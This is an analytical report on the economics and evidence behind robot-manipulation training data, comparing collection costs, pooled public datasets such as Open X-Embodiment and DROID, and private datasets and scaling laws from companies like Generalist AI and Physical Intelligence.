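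Supply has nevertheless grown quickly. In August 2026 the Chinese company Maniformer announced a million hours of data not tied to any robot body, according to Gasgoo's *After 1 Million Hours, Why Are Robots Still "Hungry"?* (2026). Scale AI, an American data supplier, collected more than 100,000 hours in a year, according to its robotics manager in Davison's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. Memories.ai, which pays gig workers to film themselves, has three leading AI laboratories as customers, according to Shao's *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (2026). But robot makers complain in Yicai Global's *China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026) that the data they buy is uneven in quality and that collection halls lack the complexity of real workplaces.

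### What 270,000 hours would cost

Generalist AI had 270,000 hours of manipulation data in November 2025 and was adding more than 10,000 a week, according to its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. Recording 270,000 hours would take at least 135 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year, and recording 10,000 hours a week would take at least 250 people working 40 hours each. These are minimums because nobody records the whole time they are working. At the teleoperation yield that Lee and colleagues measured, 10,000 hours a week would take about 1,070 people, or about 670 if each person recorded three usable hours a shift, five shifts a week.

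The table shows what the full 270,000 hours would cost under different assumptions. The American rows use $40 an hour, a $30 wage plus a third for benefits and taxes.

| Method | Person-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| United States, with no wasted time | 135 | $11 million in wages |
| Teleoperation in the United States, 14 usable minutes per person-hour | 580 | $46 million in wages, plus $12 million for 290 robot stations used for a year |
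| Teleoperation in China, at the rate of AgiBot's busy station | 1,800–2,200 | $30–36 million in wages and robots |
| Handheld grippers in China, three usable hours per shift | 360 | $1.6 million in wages |

These figures leave out buildings, managers and quality checks. The last row is the cheapest by far, and Generalist uses thousands of collection devices alongside robots. But if gripper recordings cost as much to prepare as camera footage, preparation would add $20 million to $28 million. A dataset of this size therefore probably costs tens of millions of dollars by most methods.

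A university grant is much smaller. Suppose a professor has $500,000 over five years, about the size of the US National Science Foundation's award for early-career faculty, and spends all of it on teleoperation. After buying one $40,000 station, the professor could pay for 11,500 hours of work, which would yield about 2,700 hours of data. That is 1% of Generalist's 2025 total, and Generalist collects nearly four times as much in a week. It is also close to the largest public robot dataset, which Understanding AI puts at 3,500 hours. A single laboratory can afford plenty of data for fine-tuning, which takes 1 to 20 hours of data for many tasks, but it cannot afford pretraining data on a company's scale.

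### Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap

Generalist's dataset is large only by the standards of robotics. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, compared robot data with the data behind chatbots in an August 2025 editorial for the journal Science Robotics. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, starts from the text and images used to train a large vision-language model and converts them into the time a person would need to read and view them. The answer, which comes from a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, is around 100,000 years. A rough calculation gives a similar number for text alone:

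20 trillion tokens × 0.75 words per token ÷ 250 words a minute ≈ 60 billion minutes ≈ 114,000 years

The largest teleoperated dataset that Goldberg knew of held about one year of data and took just under a year to collect. At that pace, collecting as much training data for a robot as ChatGPT had would take 100,000 years.

One of the conclusion's three assumptions is that the pace of collection stays the same, but it has already changed. In Goldberg's unit, years of 24-hour days, Generalist had 31 years of data three months after the editorial, and Maniformer's million hours come to 114 years. Many of these hours may be worth less than teleoperated ones, because Maniformer's data is not tied to any robot body and Generalist used collection devices as well as robots. At 10,000 hours a week, Generalist alone would still need about 1,700 years to close the gap. If it doubled its rate every year,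 it would take about 11 years, but in the last of them it would need about 256,000 people recording full time.

Goldberg also assumes that an hour of reading and an hour of robot movement are equally valuable as training data. A person reads about 20,000 tokens an hour. A two-armed robot that makes 50 movements a second, each described by 16 numbers, produces 2.9 million numbers an hour. Comparing tokens with numbers, instead of hours with hours, therefore makes the gap between text and robot data more than 100 times smaller. But each movement is almost identical to the one before it, so most of those numbers add little information. The right conversion lies somewhere between these two methods, and nobody has measured it.

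Robots may need less data than chatbots, contrary to the last assumption, because their backbones have already learned from internet text and images, but how much less is a guess. Gasgoo's *Embodied Intelligence Data, How Long Until Supply Is Sufficient?* (2026) estimates that 10 million hours are needed, while the worldwide supply of good data was 500,000 hours in early 2026. A founder in the Chinese data business, who has a commercial interest in data being scarce, estimates 100 million. Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years is 876 million hours. Even on the lowest of these estimates, Generalist's 270,000 hours were less than 3% of what a general-purpose robot needs.

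Other roboticists disagree with Goldberg mainly about what to do next. In May 2025 he hosted a debate at a conference in Atlanta on whether data would solve robotics. The speakers included Daniela Rus of MIT and Russ Tedrake of Toyota Research Institute, according to The Robot Report and It Can Think's newsletter post *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*. The post argues that access to data is changing the field whichever side is right. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* quotes a more cautious view, that robots will probably need both data and engineered models. Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA expect scaling to produce highly capable humanoids within a few years, according to The Robot Report's introduction to an interview with Goldberg. Generalist AI declared that data no longer limits robotics, but it sells models trained on its own data. Alan Fern,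 a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told Rest of World that the scaling approach is "just very unproven", according to Scroll.in.

Goldberg accepts that large learned models will eventually win. In the editorial, Goldberg proposes getting robots into paid work sooner with "good old-fashioned engineering", so that they can collect data there. Engineers would split a job into parts they can test separately, such as a program that calculates the joint angles for a given gripper position and another that plans a path around obstacles. Learned models would handle the parts that are hard to program by hand, such as finding a good grip on an unfamiliar parcel. The robot would start with a narrow job and learn related ones from the data it collects.

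Goldberg's example is Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, so he has a stake in this argument. Ambi's parcel-sorting robots collected 22 years of data in four years. They now also stack parcels, and people step in when a robot drops one. The 22 years come to about 193,000 hours, which is comparable to Generalist's dataset, and customers helped pay for it. But Ambi's data is far less varied than Generalist's, because its robots sorted more than 100 million parcels with much the same movement, taking about seven seconds for each.

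### Robots that collect data while they work

Many people in the industry expect a self-reinforcing loop in which working robots record data, the data improves the model, and the better model attracts customers who deploy more robots. Karl Pertsch, who helped organise the largest pooled academic dataset, told Davison that the cost of robot data will fall quickly once robots earn money while they collect it. Universities do not run fleets of commercial robots, so such a loop would give companies an advantage that no grant or GPU cluster could offset.

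The best evidence that robots can learn on the job comes from Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), which describes a training method called RECAP. Researchers first fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of a task. The robot then attempted the task repeatedly, while people marked each attempt as a success or failure and an expert sometimes took over to correct a mistake. A second network, the value function, learned from these records to predict how many steps remained until the task was done.

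The value function then graded every action. Suppose it predicts 400 steps remaining, and after the robot has taken 50 more steps it predicts 330. The robot has saved 20 steps compared with the prediction:

400 − 50 − 330 = 20

This number is called the advantage. The policy trains on all the recordings, good and bad, with each action labeled positive if its advantage was above a threshold for the task. Human corrections are always labeled positive. When the robot is working, the policy is always given the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that earned that label in training. This lets the policy learn from mistakes that ordinary training on demonstrations would copy or throw away.

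RECAP more than doubled successful tasks per hour in making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved failures. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours. One round of practice was often enough for a large gain. The company ran these tests itself. The gains came from practising each task separately, starting from a model pretrained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and people still had to judge the attempts and reset the scene. The method is public, and *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts it to NVIDIA's GR00T for humanoids in shops. A university could also use the method, but only on the few robots it has.

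There is less evidence from paying customers. Physical Intelligence (2026) published results from two partners, Weave, whose robots fold clothes in laundromats, and Ultra, whose robots pack warehouse orders. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to pretraining, repeated missed grasps per load of laundry fell by 42% and interventions by remote staff fell by 50%. Ultra's robots packed more items per hour after Physical Intelligence did the same with Ultra's data. Weave and Ultra wrote up these results themselves, and they did not separate recordings of paid work from demonstrations that operators made for training, so some of the gains may come from the demonstrations.

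Few robots do useful work yet. Agility Robotics, one of the most experienced humanoid makers, earned $174,362 in the first half of 2026 and had three robots at its main customer, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). The founder of LinkerBot estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but that only a few thousand do useful work. Physical Intelligence had no revenue when it was negotiating a valuation of about $20 billion, according to Dina's October report, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026). Deepak Pathak, who runs Skild AI, described to Understanding AI a "chicken-and-egg problem" in which robots must be useful before customers will deploy them, but need data to become useful.

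A company doesn't need an enormous number of robots to start the loop. With 250 robots each recording 40 hours a week, it would match Generalist's 10,000 hours in a week, and Ultra says it is scaling toward hundreds of deployments. But a working robot repeats the same work, and its most useful recordings are probably the ones where something goes wrong. Ultra reports that one robot ran a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time, people controlled it for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour day, and better robots will produce even fewer corrections.

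The data is also most useful on the kind of robot that recorded it, though skills can transfer between different kinds. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 folded laundry with a pair of industrial arms using folding data from much smaller, hobby-grade arms, but it had already trained on other tasks with the industrial arms. A company that makes both the robots and the model can reuse its recordings directly, while a company that supplies models for other firms' robots depends on skills transferring, for example from a laundry robot to one that packs boxes.

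## Pooled academic datasets and what models trained on them can do

The cheapest way for a university to get more robot data is to use another laboratory's. This works only if recordings from one robot help train a different one, which researchers have been testing since 2023 by combining their datasets. Public collections now contain thousands of hours of recordings, partly because robot makers have released their own data. On some household tasks, models trained on these collections match company models when both are fine-tuned on the same local demonstrations. The results depend heavily on the backbone and on how developers choose and mix the recordings.

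### Open X-Embodiment: 22 robots in one format

The best-known pool is Open X-Embodiment. Researchers at 21 institutions built it by combining 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, *Open X-Embodiment*, 2023). The first version held more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot, including single arms, two-armed robots and four-legged ones. The pool had grown to 2.4 million recordings by 2025, according to *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025). Franka arms, which many laboratories own, appear in the most distinct scenes, but xArm and Google robots supply the most recordings because a few of their datasets are very large. Most of the skills are variations on picking something up and putting it down.

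The organisers converted every dataset to a common file format, which makes the data easy to load but allows any number of cameras and any kind of control. To train their own RT-X models, O'Neill and colleagues also picked one camera view per dataset, resized the images, and reduced every action to the seven numbers RT-2 uses to control a gripper. They then rescaled each dataset's actions separately. If the largest step is 5 cm in one robot's data and 1 cm in another's, the same output of 0.5 moves the first gripper 2.5 cm and the second 0.5 cm.

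The datasets' actions are only roughly aligned. O'Neill and colleagues did not align the robots' coordinate frames, so the same action value may move one arm forward and another sideways. The values are positions in some datasets and velocities in others. The model can infer which convention applies only from the camera image.

### Pooled training against one laboratory's data

O'Neill and colleagues trained two existing Google designs, RT-1 (35 million parameters) and RT-2 (55 billion), on pooled data from nine kinds of robot arm. They called the resulting models RT-1-X and RT-2-X and ran 3,600 trials on six robots. The results date from 2023 and the models are now old, but few later experiments have tested pooling so directly.

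Pooling helped laboratories with little data a lot. The team compared RT-1-X with the models that five laboratories had built for their own small datasets. RT-1-X did better in four of the five, and its average success rate was 50% higher in relative terms (for example, 60% instead of 40%). It also beat RT-1 trained on each laboratory's data alone by the same margin. RT-1 and RT-1-X have the same architecture, so this gain came from the other laboratories' recordings.

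Where a laboratory already had a large dataset, the smaller network got worse:

| Test | Laboratory's own method | RT-1, local data only | RT-1-X, pooled data | RT-2-X, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm at Stanford | 13% | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm at Berkeley | 13% | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google robot | – | 92% | 73% | 91% |

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that RT-1-X was too small to absorb so much varied data. RT-2-X did not have this problem, but its scores alone are weak evidence about the effect of pooling, because it also has a far larger network and a backbone trained on internet images and text.

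Comparing RT-2 with RT-2-X removes that difference. The team tested Google's robot on skills that appeared in Bridge, a dataset recorded on the inexpensive WidowX arm, but not in the robot's own data. RT-2, trained on Google's recordings, succeeded in 27.3% of attempts, and RT-2-X in 75.8%. Without Bridge in the pool, RT-2-X's rate fell to 42.8%, which is good evidence that one robot can gain skills from another's recordings. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, however, pooling did not help (62% for RT-2 and 61% for RT-2-X).

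The pooled data did not make up for a lack of web pretraining. A version of RT-2-X with 5 billion parameters scored 48.7% on the same skills when it started from a web-trained network, and 0% when trained from scratch. The experiments also did not include a robot that was new to the model, which is the case that matters most to a laboratory with an unusual arm.

### DROID: one robot in 564 scenes

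Unlike Open X-Embodiment, which covers many robots in few places, *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) covers one robot in many places. Thirteen institutions in North America, Asia and Europe built 18 copies of the same setup, a Franka arm with three cameras on a wheeled, height-adjustable desk. Over 12 months, 50 people steered the arms with virtual-reality controllers and recorded 76,000 successful demonstrations in 564 scenes across 52 buildings. These total 350 hours, an average of only seven usable hours per person. The team published everything under a CC BY 4.0 licence, which lets anyone, including companies, reuse the data with credit.

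DROID's collection software encouraged variety. Collectors listed the possible tasks at each new scene, and the software picked one at random for each recording so that they couldn't keep repeating the easy ones. It also occasionally prompted them to move a camera, change the lighting or add objects. Collectors usually moved to a new scene after about 20 minutes. Khazatsky and colleagues count 311 scenes in the 1.4 million recordings that Open X-Embodiment had at the time, or about 4,500 recordings per scene, compared with about 135 in DROID.

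To test whether this variety was useful, the team trained policies for six tasks, from closing a waffle maker to cooking lentils. One version used only the 50 to 150 demonstrations of the task. The others drew half of each training batch from those demonstrations and half from either DROID or a selection of Open X-Embodiment. With 50 local demonstrations and 76,000 from DROID, this mixture gives a local recording about 1,500 times the weight of a DROID one:

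(0.5 ÷ 50) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 76,000) = 1,520

Each policy had ten attempts per task under familiar conditions and ten more under changed ones, such as extra objects on the table. The version with DROID beat the next best by 22 percentage points in familiar conditions and by 17 in changed ones. The test favoured DROID over Open X-Embodiment because every attempt used DROID's own setup. DROID's advantage over local data alone is more informative, since most laboratories would use the dataset by adding it to their own data.

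### OpenVLA against a closed model

OpenVLA's 2024 win over Google's RT-2-X is the best-known success of an open model in robotics. OpenVLA's success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher, or about 38 more successes in 230 attempts. The developers ran 17 tasks ten times each on the WidowX arm and 12 tasks five times each on Google's robot, with the same starting positions for every model. Most of the additional successes came on the WidowX, since the two models were about equal on Google's robot. The developers could make the comparison only because Google DeepMind gave them early access to RT-2-X through an online service.

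OpenVLA and RT-2-X both learned from Open X-Embodiment, and RT-2-X was closed only in that its weights were private. OpenVLA trained on 970,000 recordings and RT-2-X on 350,000. The result therefore shows that a mostly academic team could use public recordings better than Google had a year earlier. It doesn't show how public recordings compare with a large private collection, though people sometimes read it as public data beating private data.

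A separate experiment in *OpenVLA* measures what pretraining on the pooled data adds. The team fine-tuned several models on seven Franka tasks, using 10 to 150 demonstrations per task, and gave each model 129 attempts. On varied tasks, where the robot had to pick the right object from several, OpenVLA did better than the same backbone without robot pretraining. On narrow tasks, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, a small policy trained only on the local demonstrations did as well as OpenVLA or better.

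*A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that many later models started from OpenVLA. It also describes OpenVLA-OFT, an improved way of fine-tuning OpenVLA that outputs several movements at once, as exact numbers instead of tokens. On LIBERO, Zhang and colleagues list OpenVLA at 76.5%, OpenVLA-OFT at 97.1% and π0.5 at 96.9%. Better fine-tuning therefore raised OpenVLA's score by more than 20 points without any new robot data in pretraining.

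### The larger open datasets of 2025 and 2026

Robot makers have since released larger datasets than universities had produced. AgiBot, Galaxea and Fourier each published recordings from their own robots, and the data company GenRobot published recordings from handheld grippers. The table lists the sizes of the main public datasets.

| Dataset | Hours | Robot | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeData V2 (2023) | About 100 | WidowX, an inexpensive arm | 24 environments |
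| Fourier ActionNet (2025) | About 140 | Fourier humanoids with robot hands | Tabletops |
| DROID (2024) | 350 | Franka arm | 564 scenes in 52 buildings |
| Galaxea Open-World (2025) | About 500 | Galaxea's two-armed robot on wheels | 50 scenes in homes, kitchens, shops and offices |
| AgiBot World (2025) | About 3,000 | AgiBot's two-armed G1 | Staged homes, shops, restaurants, offices and industrial sites |
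| YAM dataset (2026) | Over 3,500 | Two inexpensive YAM arms | Varied backgrounds |
| AIRoA MoMa 5k (2026) | 5,025 | 44 Toyota robots on wheels | Five sites |
| RealOmni-Open (2025) | Over 13,000 | None, as people used handheld grippers | Household tasks |

*Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) presents the YAM dataset, which covers 195 tasks on a two-armed station costing $8,000. A laboratory can buy nearly four of these stations for the price of one AgiBot G1, which costs $30,000, though wages are still the larger cost.

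*AIRoA MoMa* (2026) describes the newest and largest of the robot sets, which a Japanese robotics association released in November. It contains 1.18 million short recordings, but in 35.7% of them the robot is driving from one place to another rather than manipulating objects. Each recording is labeled with its site and robot, so researchers can train on four sites and test on the fifth.

Published dataset sizes also vary with what people count. *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) puts DROID at 95,000 recordings and 500 hours, while Khazatsky and colleagues, who made it, report 76,000 and 350. They also published about 16,000 failed attempts that they left out of their total, which probably explains most of the difference.

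The seven robot datasets in the table add up to about 12,600 hours, slightly more than Physical Intelligence used for π0 in 2024. Adding RealOmni-Open, which *RxBrain* (2026) describes, roughly doubles the total, to about a tenth of what Generalist had in November 2025. Companies use public datasets as well as their own. The Qwen-RobotManip model draws on more than 11,000 hours from nine open datasets, although about a third of those hours come from a simulator.

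### What open data buys in 2026

OpenEAI-VLA is the clearest recent case of a robot model pretrained entirely on public data. Its developers, mostly at Chinese universities and research institutes, used selected parts of Open X-Embodiment and nothing else for robot pretraining. They then fine-tuned it and several rival models on the same demonstrations from their own low-cost arm. *OpenEAI-Platform* reports these success rates:

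| Model | Robot data for pretraining | Clear table | Make tea | Fold towel | Fold T-shirt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Mostly private | 96% | 80% | 80% | 83% | 85% |
| OpenEAI-VLA | Open X-Embodiment only | 94% | 70% | 80% | 83% | 82% |
| π0 | Mostly private | 92% | 60% | 73% | 75% | 75% |
| ACT | None | 72% | 60% | 33% | 0% | 41% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Open X-Embodiment only | 68% | 0% | 27% | 0% | 24% |

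The differences among the top three are small. The percentages are consistent with 50 attempts at clearing the table, 10 at making tea, 15 at folding a towel and 12 at folding a T-shirt. If so, OpenEAI-VLA had exactly one more success than π0 in each task, and the totals out of 87 attempts were 78 for π0.5, 76 for OpenEAI-VLA and 72 for π0. The experiment is too small to rank them, but a large gap in favour of private data would have shown up.

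The gap between OpenEAI-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT is much larger, although both were trained on Open X-Embodiment. OpenVLA-OFT, which scores 97.1% on LIBERO, did worse here than ACT, a small policy trained only on the local demonstrations. OpenEAI-VLA has a newer backbone, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, and its developers mixed ordinary image-and-text data into the fine-tuning so that it would still recognise and locate objects. Its average was 82%, but only 30% without that extra data and 51% with the previous version of the Qwen backbone. The same public recordings can thus produce a very good or a very poor policy. Much of the improvement since 2024 also came from Alibaba, which publishes its backbones.

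Every model in this test had local demonstrations of the task, so the results do not show how well the models work zero-shot, where companies claim their largest lead.

A1, also from 2026, was trained on six public datasets plus its developers' own recordings, so it is a less pure case. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 12 tasks with their own robots, where it succeeded in 56.7% of attempts, ahead of π0.5 (47.5%) and π0 (40.8%). They also tested it on RoboChallenge, a shared benchmark of 30 real-robot tasks, where it scored 29.0%, about the same as π0 (28.3%) and well behind π0.5 (42.7%). The best model there, DM0, reached 62.0%. A1 failed every attempt at 11 of the 30 tasks, including plugging in a cable and making a sandwich.

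A1 probably led in its home tests because some of its own recordings came from the same kinds of robot. RoboChallenge is the fairer comparison. There A1, which was trained mainly on public data, roughly equalled π0, a company model from 2024, but not π0.5, from 2025. The OpenEAI-VLA result is similar for π0 but differs for π0.5, perhaps because RoboChallenge has many more tasks, and harder ones.

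### What is wrong with the pooled data

The laboratories that recorded these datasets did not plan to combine them, and differences in robot controls cause the most problems when the datasets are pooled. OpenEAI-VLA handles these differences with adapters, small layers that translate each dataset's robot readings and actions into a shared form. When the developers used one adapter for all datasets instead, the model could not produce usable movements, and its success rate was zero on every task.

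Some recordings are faulty. *OSCAR* (2026) reports keeping only two of the seven robot setups in RH20T, a public dataset. One of the excluded setups lacked the robot's joint readings, and in another the camera calibration was so far off that the computed position of the arm did not match the image. OpenVLA's developers removed steps from Bridge in which the recorded action was zero in every dimension, because a policy that learns to copy such steps can stop moving. Zhang and colleagues deleted recordings with missing frames or timestamps, along with long stretches in which the robot barely moved.

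Repetition is harder to spot than broken data. Google's RT-1 dataset has 130,000 recordings but, by Khazatsky and colleagues' count, only two scenes. Newer collections have a similar problem. In AIRoA MoMa 5k, one type of task accounts for 71,258 recordings, or 6% of the total, while an even split across its 93 types would give each about 1%.

Language labels vary as well. Open X-Embodiment has instructions for only some of its recordings. O'Neill and colleagues counted 160,266 tasks in the pool, while Khazatsky and colleagues counted 217 distinct verbs. Much of the apparent variety therefore comes from repeating the same actions with different objects. The DROID team paid crowd workers to write up to three instructions for each recording. According to *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026), Galaxea labelled the individual steps within a task.

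Adding data can also make a model worse. When the OpenEAI-VLA developers added a small amount of public handheld-gripper data to the pretraining mixture, the average success rate dropped from 82% to 61%. Towel folding fell from 80% to 40%, and no task improved. OpenVLA had trouble with DROID despite the dataset's quality. With DROID at only 10% of the mixture, the model still predicted its actions poorly late in training, so the developers removed it as a precaution. They suspected that data this varied needed a larger model or a larger share of the mixture. RT-1-X had much the same problem a year earlier.

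### Whether selection makes up for size

Developers deal with these faults by leaving out some data and changing how often the model sees the rest. OpenVLA was trained on fewer than half of the 2 million recordings then in Open X-Embodiment. Its developers kept only single-arm datasets with a camera facing the scene, then sampled them using the dataset weights from Octo, an earlier open model. Octo's developers had set these weights by judgement, raising the share of varied datasets and lowering or removing repetitive ones. Khazatsky and colleagues also removed a tabletop dataset that made up 5% of that mixture, because its layouts and tasks were so repetitive and its files so large.

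Zhang and colleagues used a simpler rule and sampled every dataset equally often, whatever its size. If they used all of DROID and all of AgiBot World, which is about 8.5 times as long, each hour of DROID would appear in training about 8.5 times as often as each hour of AgiBot World. They also balanced the kinds of robot within each dataset. They did not report how A1 performs when trained without these rules, so it is unclear how much the rules helped.

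The best controlled evidence comes from DROID. Khazatsky and colleagues drew two subsets of 7,362 recordings each, about a tenth of the dataset. One came from the 20 scenes with the most recordings, and the other was a random sample across all the scenes. They trained policies with each subset and tested them under changed conditions. The policies trained with the random sample did better, so a greater variety of scenes helped even when the number of recordings was the same. Policies trained with the full dataset did at least as well as those trained with the random sample on all three tasks tested.

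In a review of 183 works, Sa and colleagues similarly find that using a variety of robots and training on several kinds of data together improve performance in new situations more reliably than size alone. Pooling suits universities in this respect because 13 institutions already have different kitchens, offices and laboratories, while AgiBot had to build its settings.

OpenEAI-VLA, trained on selected public data, came within two successes of π0.5 in 87 attempts, with local demonstrations for every task. π0.5 was trained on a mostly private set of more than 10,000 hours. Generalist's collection is more than 20 times larger than that set, and a well-chosen public mixture may not be able to compete with it. That depends partly on how much robots still gain from each additional hour of data.

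## Private data at scale and the evidence that it improves robots

The largest datasets are private, so it is hard to study in public how much robots gain from each additional hour of data. Generalist has published the most detailed evidence. It pretrained GEN-0, announced in November 2025, on 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation, and GEN-1, five months later, on more than 500,000 hours. GEN-1's dataset is roughly 20 times the size of the main public datasets combined.

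### GEN-0 and the effect of more pretraining

Generalist said in April 2026 that all the pretraining data for both models came from people wearing low-cost recording devices. When it announced GEN-0, the company said it also collected data with robots, so those recordings presumably went into fine-tuning.

Generalist AI first tested how large a model must be to make use of so much data. It trained versions with 1, 6 and 7 billion parameters and measured their prediction error on a long task it had kept out of training. Prediction error is the gap between the movement a model predicts next and the movement in the recording. The 1-billion-parameter version stopped improving early, while the two larger ones kept improving, and the largest did best. The company calls the smallest model's plateau ossification, a term from language-model research for a network that can no longer absorb new training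 data. It believed nobody had seen this in robotics before, although a similar problem had appeared in Google's RT-1-X with pooled academic data in 2023. If the result holds generally, a laboratory that obtained hundreds of thousands of hours of data could not put them to use in a small model.

The company then pretrained models on different amounts of its data and fine-tuned each on 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food. The fine-tuning data came from different people and places than the pretraining data, so the models could not benefit from having seen the same rooms before. Prediction error fell on all 16 sets as the pretraining data grew. Blind comparisons on real robots also showed higher success with more pretraining data, when each model had only 5.6 hours of task data for fine-tuning. The best models, which reached 99% on some tasks, combined the full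 pretraining dataset with all 550 or more hours of task data. In late 2025, a very large private dataset clearly helped, but the highest reliability still took hundreds of hours of recordings of the tasks themselves.

The kind of data mattered too. Generalist AI compared eight pretraining datasets from three outside suppliers, ranging from recordings of specific tasks to recordings of people doing whatever they liked. On tasks that need dexterity, the prediction error ranged from 0.00302 to 0.00316, a spread of about 5%. Combining two of one supplier's datasets gave a higher error than using either alone, but did better on a second measure, which penalises a model for proposing movements unlike any that people made. The company concluded that quality and diversity matter more than volume.

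Using data on this scale also takes unusual equipment, and a university given the whole dataset would still need somewhere to store it. Generalist AI processed dozens of petabytes on about 10,000 processor cores and had new internet lines laid to bring the recordings in. Its system could feed a model 6.85 years of recordings per day of training, so one pass through 270,000 hours, or about 31 years, takes four and a half days.

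### GEN-1 and the jump to 99%

Generalist reports that robots running GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on tasks where GEN-0 managed 64%, and where a model without pretraining managed 19%. These averages match the scores it gives for three tasks:

| Task | GEN-0 design without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
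| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data for each task. Since the base model had never trained on a robot, it had to learn both the robot's body and the job from that hour. In longer runs the company published, its robots folded more than 200 boxes in a row and packed more than 100 phones without help. If the box run was typical rather than the best of several, the true failure rate for folding boxes is probably below 1.5%.

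The comparison between 19% and 64% is good evidence that pretraining works, because the models differed only in pretraining. It does not show how much of the gain required 270,000 hours, since a model pretrained on a tenth of that might have done nearly as well on these tasks.

The comparison between 64% and 99% is much weaker evidence about data, because Generalist changed several things between the two models and outsiders cannot tell which mattered most. It nearly doubled the dataset and used more compute, but it also improved the pretraining method, added human guidance and reinforcement learning from the robots' own practice, and changed how the model runs on the robot. The company describes GEN-1 as a system and not just a set of weights.

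All the success rates compare Generalist's models only with one another. The only comparison with another company's model is on speed. GEN-1 folded a box in about 12 seconds, while GEN-0 and Physical Intelligence's π0 took about 34 seconds with identical boxes. Generalist chose the task, and the two slower models were already older by then.

### What the scaling formula implies for a rival

Generalist AI fitted a formula to its results that predicts a model's error on a task after fine-tuning:

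L(D) = (Dc/D)^α

*D* is the size of the pretraining dataset, which the company counts in recorded sequences of movement, and *L* is the prediction error. The constant *Dc* differs between tasks and sets the general level of the error. The relationship is a power law, and its exponent α sets how quickly the error falls as the dataset grows. The company used the formula to estimate how well a model pretrained on a billion sequences would handle clothes, including sorting, buttoning and hanging them.

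The text of the announcement gives no value for α, so the value of 0.2 here is purely illustrative. With ten times the data, the error becomes 10^(−0.2), or 0.63, of what it was, a cut of 37%. Now take a rival with 20,000 hours and a leader with 500,000, and assume that an hour holds the same number of sequences in both datasets. When one error is divided by the other, *Dc* cancels out:

(500,000 ÷ 20,000)^0.2 = 25^0.2 ≈ 1.9

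The rival has only a twenty-fifth of the leader's data, but its error is just 1.9 times as high. The advantage from having more data depends on α. If α were 0.1, the rival's error would be only 1.4 times the leader's, and if α were 0.4, it would be 3.6 times.

The exponent α also determines how close a rival can get without matching the leader's dataset. To come within 10% of the leader's error, the rival needs 62% as much data if α is 0.2, but only 39% if α is 0.1. When α is small, a smaller, cheaper dataset gives nearly as low an error, and the leader has to keep multiplying its own dataset to stay visibly ahead.

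The size of the lead also depends on how fast each side adds data. If the leader and the rival each add 10,000 hours a week, after a year the leader has 1,020,000 hours and the rival 540,000, and at α = 0.2 the rival's error is only 1.14 times the leader's. To keep its full lead, the leader must grow its dataset by the same percentage as the rival. Starting from 500,000 hours against the rival's 20,000, that means adding 25 hours for each hour the rival adds. A commercial fleet that doubles every year could do that, but a company that pays a fixed number of people to make recordings could not.

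Generalist AI's formula also lets the predicted error approach zero as data grows. Formulas for language models often add a constant *E* for the error that no amount of data removes. If *E* were as large as the rest of the leader's error, the rival in the example would have only 1.45 times the leader's error, and both would gain little from collecting more data.

### What public studies find about the exponent

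In *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) estimated such exponents from published research. They screened 327 papers for experiments that reported success rates for different amounts of training data, then fitted a power law with a floor to each experiment. Across 131 experiments, the average exponent was 0.276 and the median 0.217. At the median exponent, halving the failure rate takes about 24 times as much data.

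The exponent was much larger on tasks that resembled the training data (0.389 on average) than on unfamiliar ones (0.155). The table shows what each value would mean, alongside the illustrative 0.2. The language-model figure comes from a 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, which Sartor and Thompson cite.

| Exponent α | Source of the value | Cut in error from ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error | Error with 20,000 hours, relative to 500,000 |
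|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.076 | Language models | 16% | 9,100 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.155 | Robots, unfamiliar tasks | 30% | 88 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | Illustrative | 37% | 32 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.276 | Robots, all experiments | 47% | 12 times | 2.4 times |
| 0.389 | Robots, familiar tasks | 59% | 6 times | 3.5 times |

The rows show different kinds of error. Sartor and Thompson's exponents describe how often robots fail, Generalist's formula how accurately a model predicts movements, and the language figure how well a model predicts text. Still, each extra hour of data seems to help least in zero-shot tests on unfamiliar tasks, where companies claim their largest lead.

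The exponents are also rough, and probably too high. Sartor and Thompson kept only experiments whose exponent was between 0 and 1 in size, which removed cases where more data made a robot worse. Many experiments had just three data points. A power law with a floor has three adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through any three points that level off, and a good fit therefore proves little. Sartor and Thompson note that robotics researchers often test on conditions that overlap with the training data. Most of the papers concern datasets far smaller than Generalist's.

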